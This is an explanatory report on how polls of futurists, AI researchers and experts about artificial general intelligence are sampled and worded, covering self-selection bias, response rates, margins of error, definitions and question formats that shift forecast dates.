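# Surveys of futurists about AGI: how they work and what they can tell planners

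## Foresight work and the question of AGI

Strategic foresight is the practice of working through several possible futures to help a government, company or charity make better decisions today. The people who do it call themselves either foresight practitioners or futurists. In recent years several of their organisations have polled them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work, to find out when they expect it, how dangerous they think it will be and how ready their institutions are for it. The value of their answers to planners depends partly on what futurists are good at, and their own professional body says that predicting the future is not their goal.

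### What foresight practitioners do

The Association of Professional Futurists traces American foresight work to the years after the Second World War, when Herman Kahn of the research organisation RAND began using scenarios to think through the consequences of nuclear war. Two other RAND analysts, Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon, later developed the Delphi method, a way of polling experts in rounds. Royal Dutch Shell made scenarios famous in business in the 1970s.

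The association divides a futurist's work into six activities. The futurist frames the question, scans for signs of change, and describes a baseline future and some alternatives. The client then chooses the future it prefers, tries out prototypes or simulations of possible futures, and draws up strategies for adapting.

Scenarios usually come from a simple method described in *Using The Future* (Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, 2025). Scenario writers pick two critical uncertainties, cross them in a two-by-two grid, and write a story for each of the four boxes. An education ministry might choose how fast AI improves and whether a few firms or many control it. Officials can then check a teacher-training plan against each scenario to see where it fails.

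Some futurists are permanent staff in companies, governments, universities and non-profits, and others work as consultants. Schwarz and Wach (2024), in *Strategic foresight*, report a survey of senior executives at 400 American and European companies with at least 10,000 employees each. Work on trends was more common than work on scenarios. A slight majority of the companies bought their trend scanning from outside, while scenario work was split evenly between consultants and in-house staff. Companies also shared the findings in reports more often than in workshops. Schwarz and Wach regret this because they doubt that reports influence anyone. A corporate futurist who answers a question about AGI may therefore spend far more time on trend reports than on scenarios.

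Nobody knows how many futurists there are. The association, which has 500 members, cites estimates of 5,000 to 15,000. Andy Hines of the University of Houston's foresight programme writes in *Getting a handle on who is doing foresight* that the field has "painfully little data" on this. A first count by Hines and colleagues put the share of Fortune 500 companies that practise foresight at 25%. The lack of data makes futurists harder to survey, because there is no full list from which to draw a sample.

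### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a possible future, and a forecast gives it a probability. The association uses weather to explain the difference. A forecaster might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, but someone without a forecast can still plan to walk in the park if the sun shines and read a book if it rains. The association concedes that a given scenario "probably will never happen".

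Forecasts and scenarios also have to be checked differently. A forecaster who has given a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days can count how many were wet, and should find about seventy. Scenarios can't be scored this way. They are judged by whether the people who used them made better decisions, which *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the British government's foresight manual from GO-Science, says is hard to prove afterwards.

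Many futurists avoid forecasting on principle. According to GO-Science, forecasting models extend past trends and assume that the system works in a fixed way, so they become less reliable the further out they go. Futures thinking allows for the system itself to change. The manual illustrates this as a cone that widens with time, with the continuation of present trends as a line down the middle. The OECD's public-sector innovation team similarly objects in *Futures and foresight* that forecasts project the future in a straight line.

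This criticism is fair for a model that extrapolates GDP but weaker for people who forecast AGI, because they can put 10% or 60% on an abrupt break with the past. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and four researchers directed and checked, reports that the median date for AGI among users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026. The 2033 date is for a version of AGI with a lower bar than many, but forecasters who revised their dates this much were not extending a straight line.

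All futurists forecast "to some extent", according to the Association of Professional Futurists, and the baseline future in a set of scenarios is effectively a forecast. Still, many futurists would rather not make forecasts, and an organiser who asks them for the year AGI will arrive is asking for one.

### Why AGI is awkward for futurists

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Navigating the AGI Discourse in Foresight* describes a profession divided over AGI. Views range from seeing it as a breakthrough that will carry humanity into a new era of intelligence and automation to seeing it as an existential risk that could slip out of human control and endanger civilisation. The institute wants practitioners to stretch their clients' imaginations while staying relevant to business, but it isn't sure how they should do both. It polled its network of practitioners on the problem, then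 had two of its futurists and a research head from the software company SAP discuss the results.

Facilitators usually steer a polarised workshop towards the middle. GO-Science's manual tells them that the future will most likely mix good and bad, as the present does, and that they should ask about the other side when discussion runs to one extreme. This is sensible advice for a workshop on the future of transport, but facilitators who follow it in one on AGI assume an answer to the disputed question of whether the extremes are realistic possibilities. A facilitator who drops human extinction because it sounds dystopian, for example, has taken a side in that dispute. The manual does also recommend considering some extreme outcomes, since history contains radical shifts. The two-by-two grid doesn't help, because it gives each world a quarter of the page whether its chance is 1% or 50%.

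GO-Science recommends looking 10 or 20 years ahead, or more. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. If those estimates are roughly right, AGI will arrive within the period that an ordinary project on pensions or housing covers. A futurist who leaves AGI out of such a project is in effect assuming that it won't come.

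The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) describes a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in their work, and about half relied on off-the-shelf tools. In the private sector, 93% felt they had the skills to use it, compared with 53% in the public sector. Being able to get a chatbot to cluster trends or draft a scenario gives futurists no special insight into how fast the technology will improve, and they don't necessarily claim any. In Farsight's *Seven Questions for Two Futurists*, Sofie Hvitved of the Copenhagen Institute sees the role as understanding the direction of AI development more than the technologies themselves.

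Foresight organisations have mostly responded to the question of AGI by writing scenarios, a method they already knew. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five in *Advanced AI*, including some in which AI's capabilities level off. They developed the scenarios by consulting experts and by morphological analysis, which means listing the main things that could vary and working through the combinations.

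### The terms

People define AGI differently, and the choice of definition can move survey answers by decades. The short definition above would cover a single system that could do an accountant's work, a translator's work and a biologist's desk research, but not a chess program. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work. Another definition compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability, and GPT-4 scores 27% on it and GPT-5 57%. A third requires economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

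A *timeline* is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, usually the year by which the respondent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will exist. For example, a respondent with a timeline of 2040 thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040.

Survey reports usually give the *median* timeline, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by date. If five people say 2029, 2032, 2036, 2050 and 2150, the median is 2036. The average is 2059 because the 2150 answer makes it much later.

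The *interquartile range* covers the middle half of the answers and shows how much respondents disagree, which a median alone does not. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The interquartile range was 30% to 81%, meaning that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or lower and another quarter put it at 81% or higher.

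*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, on the model for estimating those probabilities or on how to value the outcomes. In a finance ministry, for example, one adviser might expect more computing power to keep improving AI while another expects progress to stall, and they might also disagree about whether mass automation would be good. More data may not settle such disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same evidence, often reach very different conclusions about AGI. Planners facing deep uncertainty tend to look for choices that would work reasonably well in many possible futures.

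### Capability, deployment and social change

Even people who share a definition can be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three:

- A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system.
- Companies and public bodies deploy it widely, in products and everyday work.
- Society changes measurably, in productivity, employment, security or relations between states.

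A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is forecasting a technical capability and the other its social effects.

The gap between the stages can be long. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to rise. This is poor evidence that AI will also have a long delay, though. Software spreads faster than electric motors (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release), and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

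The stage that matters depends on the decision. An official worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks has to watch for the capability itself, because a system can do damage before most people have access to it. An official planning for unemployment can wait for some evidence from the labour market. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

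### AI in December 2026

AI has advanced considerably since the surveys of 2022 and 2023. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations that specialise in such checking endorsed it the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September. Both are Millennium Prize Problems, so the event that divided LEAP's experts happened about fourteen years before their deadline. Mathematics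 is only one field, and AGI, by any of the usual definitions, requires ability in many. But people who answered a survey in early 2022 had never seen ChatGPT, which matters when interpreting their answers.

### The kinds of survey

Organisers have polled people about AGI in six main ways.

- A membership poll goes to an organisation's own members and contacts. The Copenhagen poll is one, and Ipsos' *Portrait of a Futurist* (2025), for which 126 futurists answered questions that the firm had already put to some 50,000 members of the public, comes close to the type, though its subject is values in general.
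- In an open online survey the organisers send an invitation round and take whoever replies, as with Fast Future and London Futurists' *The Rise and Implications of AGI*, which drew 199 responses from 42 countries in 2022.
- An expert canvassing collects the views of people whom the organisers regard as knowledgeable, such as the 231 who answered the questions about AGI by 2040 in Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*.
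- Respondents in a Delphi study see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own; for The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts assessed 40 possible regulations and guidelines.
- Surveys of AI researchers go to the people who publish in the field, and the best known, by the research group AI Impacts, ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
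- A forecasting panel such as LEAP puts dated questions to experts, to the public and to superforecasters, who are people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, and then returns to them with more.

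## Who is asked and who answers

There is no register of futurists from which a pollster could draw names at random, as there is for doctors. According to Hines (2016), in *Can I get a job as a Futurist?*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't track futurists as an occupation, and nobody needs a qualification to use the title. A 2009 profile from the bureau suggested that the country might have 500 to 1,000 professional futurists, but Hines says the number was a guess. Many foresight jobs also go by other names, so even a complete list of self-described futurists would leave out some people who do the work.

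Organisers poll whatever list they already have, and the lists reach different parts of the field. In 2015 only 15% of the Association of Professional Futurists' members (excluding students, academics and those without a posted profile) did foresight inside an organisation that employed them, whereas the Copenhagen Institute's network is specifically for people who do. No list comes close to covering everyone. Even if every member replied, a poll of the association would reach only 3% to 10% of futurists, based on the estimates it cites of how many futurists there are.

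The lists also overlap. The Association of Professional Futurists belongs to the Global Futures Society, an initiative of the Dubai Future Foundation, and the association's professional members count as part of that network. The World Economic Forum and OECD drew the respondents to their survey on AI in foresight from three pools, one of which was the foundation's contacts. Jerome Glenn, who runs The Millennium Project, answered Elon University's 2023 canvassing, and the project's UK node helped run the 2022 survey on AGI. Two polls of futurists may therefore agree partly because some of the same people answered both.

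### How three surveys found their respondents

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies asked members of its Foresight Practitioners Network how well prepared their organisations were for AGI, how much they knew about the subject and how the profession should handle the uncertainty. People join the network through their employer's partnership with the institute, which also includes either a presentation or two course places, a magazine and a discount on projects. The institute's *Futures Partnership* lists AXA, IKEA, McDonald's, H&M and Sony among its partners.

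This is a reasonable list for finding out what foresight staff at large companies think, but it probably leaves out most freelancers and academics. It is also a poor guide to how prepared companies in general are, because a company that signs up for outside help with foresight probably thinks about the future more than most.

The institute's public summary doesn't give the size of the network, the number of people who replied, the wording of the questions or any percentages. It links to the full discussion of the results, but web searches don't find that discussion. Without these details, the poll can't support any claim about how common a view is among futurists.

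The 2022 survey started from a wider set of people. Fast Future and London Futurists invited their own contacts and those of the Millennium Project's UK node, and had 199 responses by the time they presented the results that spring. The Millennium Project also posted the survey on a public web page, *"The Rise and Implications of AGI" online survey* (2022), and asked for replies from the "broadest possible global community", including AI specialists, business leaders, educators, economists, futurists and social activists. AAI Foresight's newsletter *On Reading the Past, Artificial General Intelligence, Messages in a Time Capsule* describes the respondents as invited contacts, but other people could also reply through the public page.

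The survey used an open link, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and a response rate can't be calculated. The organisers haven't announced how many contacts they wrote to or how many of the 199 respondents were futurists. The 42 countries average fewer than five responses each, so the group isn't representative of futurists anywhere. The questionnaire took 10 to 30 minutes, which must have put off some people with only a mild interest in AGI.

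The organisers reopened the survey from 14 to 22 September 2022 because so much had happened in AI in the preceding months. The 199 responses all date from before then. Asking again was a good idea, but the link was open, so the September respondents may have been different people. To find out whether anyone had changed their mind, the organisers would have had to survey the same people again and match their two sets of answers.

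A later survey by David Wood of London Futurists went further in recruiting through its own participants. In *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, Wood encouraged respondents to post some of their answers on their blogs with a link back to the survey. Such posts help spread the discussion, but they are likely to skew the sample toward people already interested in AGI, who make up most of the readers of blogs about it.

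Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center publishes much more about its methods. For their autumn 2023 canvassing, reported in *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, Rainie and Anderson (2024) sent the questionnaire directly to 2,000 experts. They had added more than 1,000 of these names that autumn, and the rest came from the centre's earlier studies, including a 2003 study of people who made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. The list includes people from technology companies, governments, universities, think tanks and campaigning organisations.

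At least one question was answered by 328 people. That would be a response rate of 16% if they had all been on the invitation list, but invitees could pass the link on, so the true rate may be lower. Imagining the Digital Future reports that 231 of the 328 answered the questions about AGI. Of the 97 who didn't, 77 answered no multiple-choice questions at all, which suggests that the subject of AGI isn't what put most of them off.

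Futurists were a small minority. Of the respondents who gave a main area of interest, 14% were "futurists or consultants", compared with 33% who were professors or teachers and 17% who were research scientists. With 328 respondents in total, that is at most about 46 people, and some of them would be consultants with no connection to foresight. The published tables don't show this group's answers separately, so the canvassing is evidence about what people who follow digital technology believe, not about futurists in particular.

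About 62% of the people Rainie and Anderson invited were in North America, as were 62% of the 216 respondents who gave a location, so North Americans were apparently no more likely to reply than anyone else. It matters more whether people who expect AGI soon were more likely to reply than people who don't, but this can't be checked because nobody knows what the non-respondents think.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 4,000 people to answer questions about AI and human resilience, and 386 did, according to its *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*. The invitation list was twice as long as in 2023, but only 58 more people responded, and the response rate fell below 10%. The centre calls its canvassings "non-scientific" because it doesn't choose the people at random.

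### An invited list with a known response rate

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The survey asked specialists how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. The researchers drew up a closed list of 92 people by choosing relevant sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally adding some individuals from elsewhere. Because the list was closed, they could calculate a response rate. After two weeks of reminders, including one at an online workshop for the same people, 51 had responded, a rate of 55.4%.

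Because the number of non-respondents is known, a reader can work out how much they could have changed the result. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that companies should assess the risks of a powerful model before deploying it. If all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, 54% of the list would still have been in favour. The possible range is much wider for Elon's canvassing, in which 45% of the 231 respondents thought it likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI exists. If we assume for simplicity that all 231 were among the original 2,000 invitees, the share for the whole list could be anything from 5% to 94%, depending on what the other 1,769 think.

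A high response rate doesn't show whether the list of invitees was good, however. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was probably biased towards experts they already knew, and that they had likely missed some leading ones. They also considered people's availability and willingness to take part when choosing whom to invite. This would have raised the response rate, because some people who were unlikely to respond would never have been invited.

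The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, later had two people assess the paper. Both rated it highly, but the first named the over-representation of safety-minded respondents as a key limitation (*Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, 2025). A post about the reviews, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, adds that over 40% of the respondents worked at AGI companies and calls for a follow-up survey that chooses its sample more carefully.

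The list of participants supports the criticism. *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues' summary of the results, names the 33 people who agreed to be identified. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind and one at GovAI itself. Outsiders can see this only because GovAI published the names, and none of the three surveys that reached futurists has published enough for a similar check on all its respondents.

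The large share of company staff has little effect on the average. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), respondents from AGI companies averaged 1.54 across the 50 statements, those from civil society 1.36 and those from academia 1.16. The overall average was 1.39, and giving the three groups equal weight lowers it only to about 1.35. Equal weighting can't correct for a preference for safety-minded people within each group. If GovAI mostly knew academics who worry about AGI, counting academics more heavily would give more weight to worried academics.

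### How self-selection distorts a result

People decide for themselves whether to answer a survey, and this biases the result if those who hold one opinion are more likely to answer than those who hold another. Statisticians have a simple formula for the size of the bias:

> bias in the respondents' mean = Cov(response probability, opinion) / mean response probability

The covariance, Cov, measures how much people's response probabilities and opinions rise and fall together. It equals the average of each person's response probability multiplied by their opinion, minus the product of the two separate averages. It is zero if the people who hold an opinion are exactly as likely to reply as everyone else.

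The formula follows from weighting each person's opinion by their chance of replying. Someone with a 30% chance of replying contributes, on average, 0.3 of a reply, so the respondents' mean is roughly the average of (response probability × opinion) divided by the average response probability. Subtracting the true mean and putting both terms over the same denominator leaves the covariance of response probability and opinion in the numerator.

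Suppose a foresight association has 1,000 members, and 300 of them expect AGI within ten years. These members find the subject exciting, and 30% of them reply to a survey about it, compared with only 10% of the other 700.

| Group | Members | Response rate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AGI within ten years | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Do not | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |

In the survey, 90 of 160 respondents, or 56%, expect AGI within ten years, which is 26 percentage points above the true share of 30% among all members. The formula gives the same gap if opinion is scored as 1 for members who expect AGI by then and 0 for the rest. The average product of opinion score and response probability is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Subtracting the product of their averages, 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048, gives a covariance of 0.042. Dividing that by the mean response probability of 0.16 gives a bias of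 about 0.26.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey by itself. If 16% of each group had replied, the survey would have been right on average. A higher rate doesn't help if the imbalance stays the same. With rates of 60% and 20%, twice as many people reply and the result is still 56%. A high rate is useful because it limits how large the imbalance can be. If 90% of all members reply, one group's response rate can't be three times the other's.

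The bias can also go the other way. If sceptics are tired of hearing about AGI and welcome a chance to say so, 30% of them might respond, compared with 10% of believers. Only 13% of the same association would then appear to expect AGI within ten years. Either bias is plausible for futurists, and none of the organisers has published evidence on which is closer to the truth, so readers shouldn't assume that self-selection skews a survey of futurists towards early dates.

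The formula accounts for differences between the respondents and the full mailing list, but not for differences between the list and the profession. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* makes a similar point about the AI safety community. People who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, so a survey of those leaders tends to miss them. Likewise, a futurist who considers AGI a fantasy may never have joined a mailing list that discusses it, and the survey would then miss that person even if everyone on the list responded.

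### Why a margin of error means little here

A margin of error shows how far a result might be off because of chance in random sampling. The public poll that Elon published alongside its 2023 canvassing used such sampling. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly selected telephone numbers and addresses, and lends a computer to people who have no internet access. With 1,021 respondents, the usual formula gives a margin of about three percentage points. Some people refuse to join the panel or answer the poll, so the real uncertainty is greater, but the margin still measures the error due to random sampling.

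The same formula gives a margin of seven points for the 199 responses to the 2022 survey and about six for the 231 people who answered Elon's AGI questions. These margins have no clear meaning, because the respondents were not a random sample of any group. In the example of the 1,000 members, "56%, plus or minus 8 points" would mean a range of 48% to 64%, well above the true figure of 30%. A list a hundred times longer would shrink the margin to less than one point but leave the estimate at 56%.

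### What organisers can do about it

The easiest improvement is to send the survey to a fixed list, give each person an individual link and publish how many people the list contains. An association or a client network already has such a list. Organisers who also want an open discussion can add a public link and report the two sets of answers separately.

Following up the people who didn't reply costs more but reduces the bias directly. In the example, 840 members ignored the survey, and 210 of them (25%) expect AGI within ten years. The organiser could telephone 100 of the 840 at random and ask only that question. If nearly all of them answer, about 25 will say yes. Combining 56% of the 160 who replied with 25% of the 840 who didn't gives 30%, the true figure. These hundred short calls would improve accuracy more than thousands of extra replies to the original email. Ordinary reminders, such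 as GovAI's, are less reliable because they may mostly bring in people like those who have already answered.

Weighting means counting some answers more heavily so that the respondents match the invitation list in known respects, such as profession or region. It removes the bias only if, within each profession or region, people's willingness to answer is unrelated to their opinions. Elon's respondents already matched its invitees on region, so weighting by region would have changed almost nothing. There is no register of futurists, so nobody knows what share of them are consultants, company staff or academics. An organiser can therefore weight the answers to match its own list, but not to match futurists as a whole.

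Reporting answers by subgroup avoids having to know the right mix of respondents. In the World Economic Forum and OECD survey, 43% of respondents who had used AI in foresight work called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. A single average would depend on how many users happened to answer, whereas readers who see both figures can apply them to their own organisation. However, subgroups are small. If about 14% of the 231 people who answered Elon's AGI questions were futurists or consultants, that subgroup had about 32 people, and one changed answer would move its result by about three percentage points.

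If an organiser has done none of this, a reader can still test how fragile a result is. For example, two-thirds of the World Economic Forum and OECD's respondents already used AI, but people who use AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If they were twice as likely, each of their replies should count for half as much, and the estimated share of users in the networks falls from two-thirds to a half. If they were three times as likely, it falls to 40%.

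## How AGI questions are worded

A survey that reaches the right people can still mislead if its questions are badly worded. Surveys about AGI mostly ask when it will arrive, how dangerous it will be and how well prepared people are. David Wood's 2023 survey is a good example of the first two kinds of question because he put the whole questionnaire online with respondents' comments, some of which explain how they understood the questions. Wood wanted to collect arguments and let people revise their views, and he said the survey was not an opinion poll, so faults that would spoil a count of opinions matter less for his purpose.

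### The definition

Wood gave respondents a "minimal definition" of AGI in three parts:

- The system is autonomous. Once started, it doesn't rely on people, for example to choose among its answers.
- It can make predictions from data, work out which actions would change an outcome, devise experiments to reduce its uncertainty, and learn when its expectations turn out wrong.
- It is at least as good as humans at all of this in every domain that interests them, including the arts, science, politics and war. It is also at least as good as they are at working out how to improve itself.

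The definition doesn't require an AGI to be conscious or choose its own goals, but it is otherwise demanding. A system that could do the work of any scientist, lawyer or accountant but judged military situations poorly wouldn't qualify, though it would under many other definitions. Respondents who skim the definition and answer with a looser idea of AGI in mind will tend to give earlier dates.

The definition also leaves open which humans the system has to match. One respondent proposed "all the cognitive abilities of an adult human" instead, while another wanted an AI that solves any task "better than any human", a much higher bar. A third would reserve the term for a system that could improve itself into a superintelligence. A fourth objected that Wood's AGI can devise experiments but not carry them out, so it would depend on people for new data. Several wanted a shorter definition. Another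 complained that "AGI" makes some people imagine Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, and others imagine a really good chatbot.

Wood asked whether respondents accepted the definition, and they could say that they didn't really like it but would answer at least some of the questions anyway. An organiser who asks this can report predicted dates separately for people who accept the definition and people who don't. If the dates are similar, disagreement over the definition probably isn't affecting the result much.

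In a follow-up survey, Transpolitica's *Anticipating AI-30* (2023), Wood tried to avoid "fruitless debates over terminology" by dropping the term AGI. He fixed the year at 2030, listed some minimum assumptions about AI by then, and asked how it would compare with the AI of 2023. The options included a burst hype bubble with few people still talking about AI, only modest gains in capability, and major leaps that took almost everyone by surprise. One respondent expected the bubble to burst but technical progress to stay fairly fast, with some surprises, which doesn't fit neatly into any single option. The options mix capability with public attention and surprise, so a count of the answers wouldn't show how capable people expect AI to be.

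### The dates on offer

Wood asked respondents for the date by which AGI would be 50% likely to exist. They could choose "already here", 3, 7, 15, 30 or 50 years, "beyond 2200", "beyond 2300" or never. Fifty years from the survey was 2073, so no option covered the years between 2073 and 2200. Someone whose best estimate was 2100 had to pick a date 27 years too early or at least 100 years too late.

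AI researchers' combined forecasts have fallen in that gap, which Wood's list doesn't cover. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report three surveys in which the combined forecasts for the full automation of labour were 2136, 2164 and 2116.

The spacing of the options also distorts earlier dates. Someone who expects AGI in 22 years will probably choose 15, the nearest option, while someone who expects it in 23 will probably choose 30. If the middle respondent's estimate moves by one year, from 2045 to 2046, the survey's median jumps from 2038 to 2053. Letting respondents write in a year avoids this, and the organiser can still group the answers afterwards.

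Respondents can also infer from a list of options which answers are normal. Four of Wood's nine options put AGI no more than 15 years away, and an unsure respondent may settle for an option near the middle. The survey page also gave ten reasons why progress might speed up and four why it might slow down. This may have led people to choose earlier dates, but Wood didn't test it by giving some people a different list.

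Respondents had to assume that no global disaster would prevent the development of AGI. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn about technical progress, but the resulting estimates can be higher than a forecast that allows for disasters. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 if no such disaster happens, and a 10% chance of a disaster that rules it out. The overall chance is then 45%.

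A single date also doesn't show how unsure a respondent is. Two people might both answer 2040, even though one thinks AGI will almost certainly arrive between 2035 and 2045 and the other thinks it could come in 2028 or 2090. One of Wood's respondents suggested also asking for the dates by which AGI is 20% and 80% likely. This would take each respondent perhaps a minute, and the 20% date is often the more useful one for someone deciding when a plan has to be ready.

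### How much wording moves the dates

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at six leading venues. The organisers wrote several versions of the important questions and assigned them at random. The groups therefore differed only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions. Comparing two separate surveys can't establish this, because both the respondents and the wording differ.

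One group answered questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to beat human workers on quality and cost at every task. Another answered questions about the full automation of labour, which requires machines to do so in every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what is feasible, not what companies will adopt, and to ignore work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

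In all three survey rounds, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were more than sixty years apart. The two dates should be nearly the same, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complicated task, and machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
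|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In the 2023 survey, asking about full automation of "occupations" instead of HLMI's "tasks", with different surrounding questions, produced a date 69 years later. The gap was only 10 years for a 10% chance, which researchers gave to HLMI by 2027 and to full automation by 2037.

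Grace and colleagues also tested two ways of asking for a date. Half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each. The other half saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that the milestone would happen within each. Researchers who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, although someone with settled views would give matching answers either way. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same bias.

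It is risky to compare surveys of futurists that use different question formats. Wood named a probability and asked for a date, the format that produced earlier dates among AI researchers. In its canvassing, Elon University named a year, 2040, and asked how likely AGI was by then. If futurists react to wording as the researchers did, Wood's respondents would seem to expect AGI sooner than Elon's even if the two groups held the same views.

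### Where 2047 and 2116 come from

Sarma and colleagues call 2047 a median estimate. Grace and colleagues got that year by fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%, so it isn't the middle answer in a sorted list. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

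These choices matter most for distant dates. A researcher might give full automation a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50, without saying when the chance will reach 50%. The simplest gamma curve through these three answers reaches 50% after 97 years, in 2120. But a gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so using one means assuming that full automation will happen eventually. If the researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that it never will, a similar curve that levels off at 60% comes within two percentage points of all three answers and reaches 50% after about 129 years, in 2152. The date of 2116 therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve, whereas 2047 falls within the fifty years covered by the survey questions. But curve-fitting can't explain the whole gap between the two dates, since the same method produced both.

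### Why the two targets give different dates

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference could explain the gap only if respondents to the other question expected disasters to set AI back by most of a century and took them into account without prompting, which seems unlikely.

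The preceding questions are a more plausible cause. Before answering about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too, so they had a very hard case in mind when they reached the main question.

People may also have read the two terms differently. A "task" can sound narrow, well specified and mostly mental, while an occupation may call for dexterity and responsibility for vaguely defined results. "Full automation of labour" also sounds like an economic event, so some respondents may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers tested the questions on people who talked aloud as they answered. This is good practice that few surveys of futurists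 seem to follow, but it evidently doesn't catch every misreading.

To separate these explanations, the organisers could ask some people about HLMI straight after the questions on surgeons and truck drivers. If their date moved most of the way to 2116, the order of the questions would be the main cause. If it hardly moved, the words "task" and "occupation" would be the likelier cause.

AI Impacts ran a newer round, with 1,580 researchers, in 2024. The announcement is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so expected dates have apparently moved earlier again. Because it doesn't give a date for either target, the 2023 figures remain the best guide to the size of the gap between them. The 2023 survey behind the headline "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" could also have supported a headline with 2116 in it.

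### Asking about risk

Wood's risk question was unusually specific. Respondents estimated the probability that, within ten years of the creation of AGI, an adverse incident involving AI would have caused the rapid deaths of at least a billion people. This is much better than asking how dangerous AGI is, because two people who answer 10% are at least estimating the chance of roughly the same event.

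The question leaves out much of what worries people about AGI. It excludes a catastrophe that kills 500 million people, one that happens in the eleventh year, a slow decline, and a permanent loss of human control in which few people die, so a respondent could answer "less than 1%" and still be very worried about AGI.

The phrase "involving AI" is the vaguest part. One respondent thought the deaths would more likely come from wars and social upheaval after AI had disrupted the economy. Another, who answered 1%, thought that deaths from AI misinformation turning people against each other would be only indirectly due to AGI. These two people might agree about the future and still give different answers. The wording could have made clear whether a war that AI helped to start would count.

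The answer is also conditional on AGI being created, so people who think it never will be can't sensibly answer. Readers have to remember the condition too. If someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 10% chance of the catastrophe within ten years of AGI's arrival, the chance they are giving to both is 5%, assuming the risk doesn't depend on when AGI comes.

Wood offered ten answers, from "over 90%" to "absolutely zero", and half of them were 3% or lower. That is sensible for a question about a rare disaster, since 3% and 0.1% are very different risks. But "less than 1%" overlaps with "less than 0.1%", so someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could choose either.

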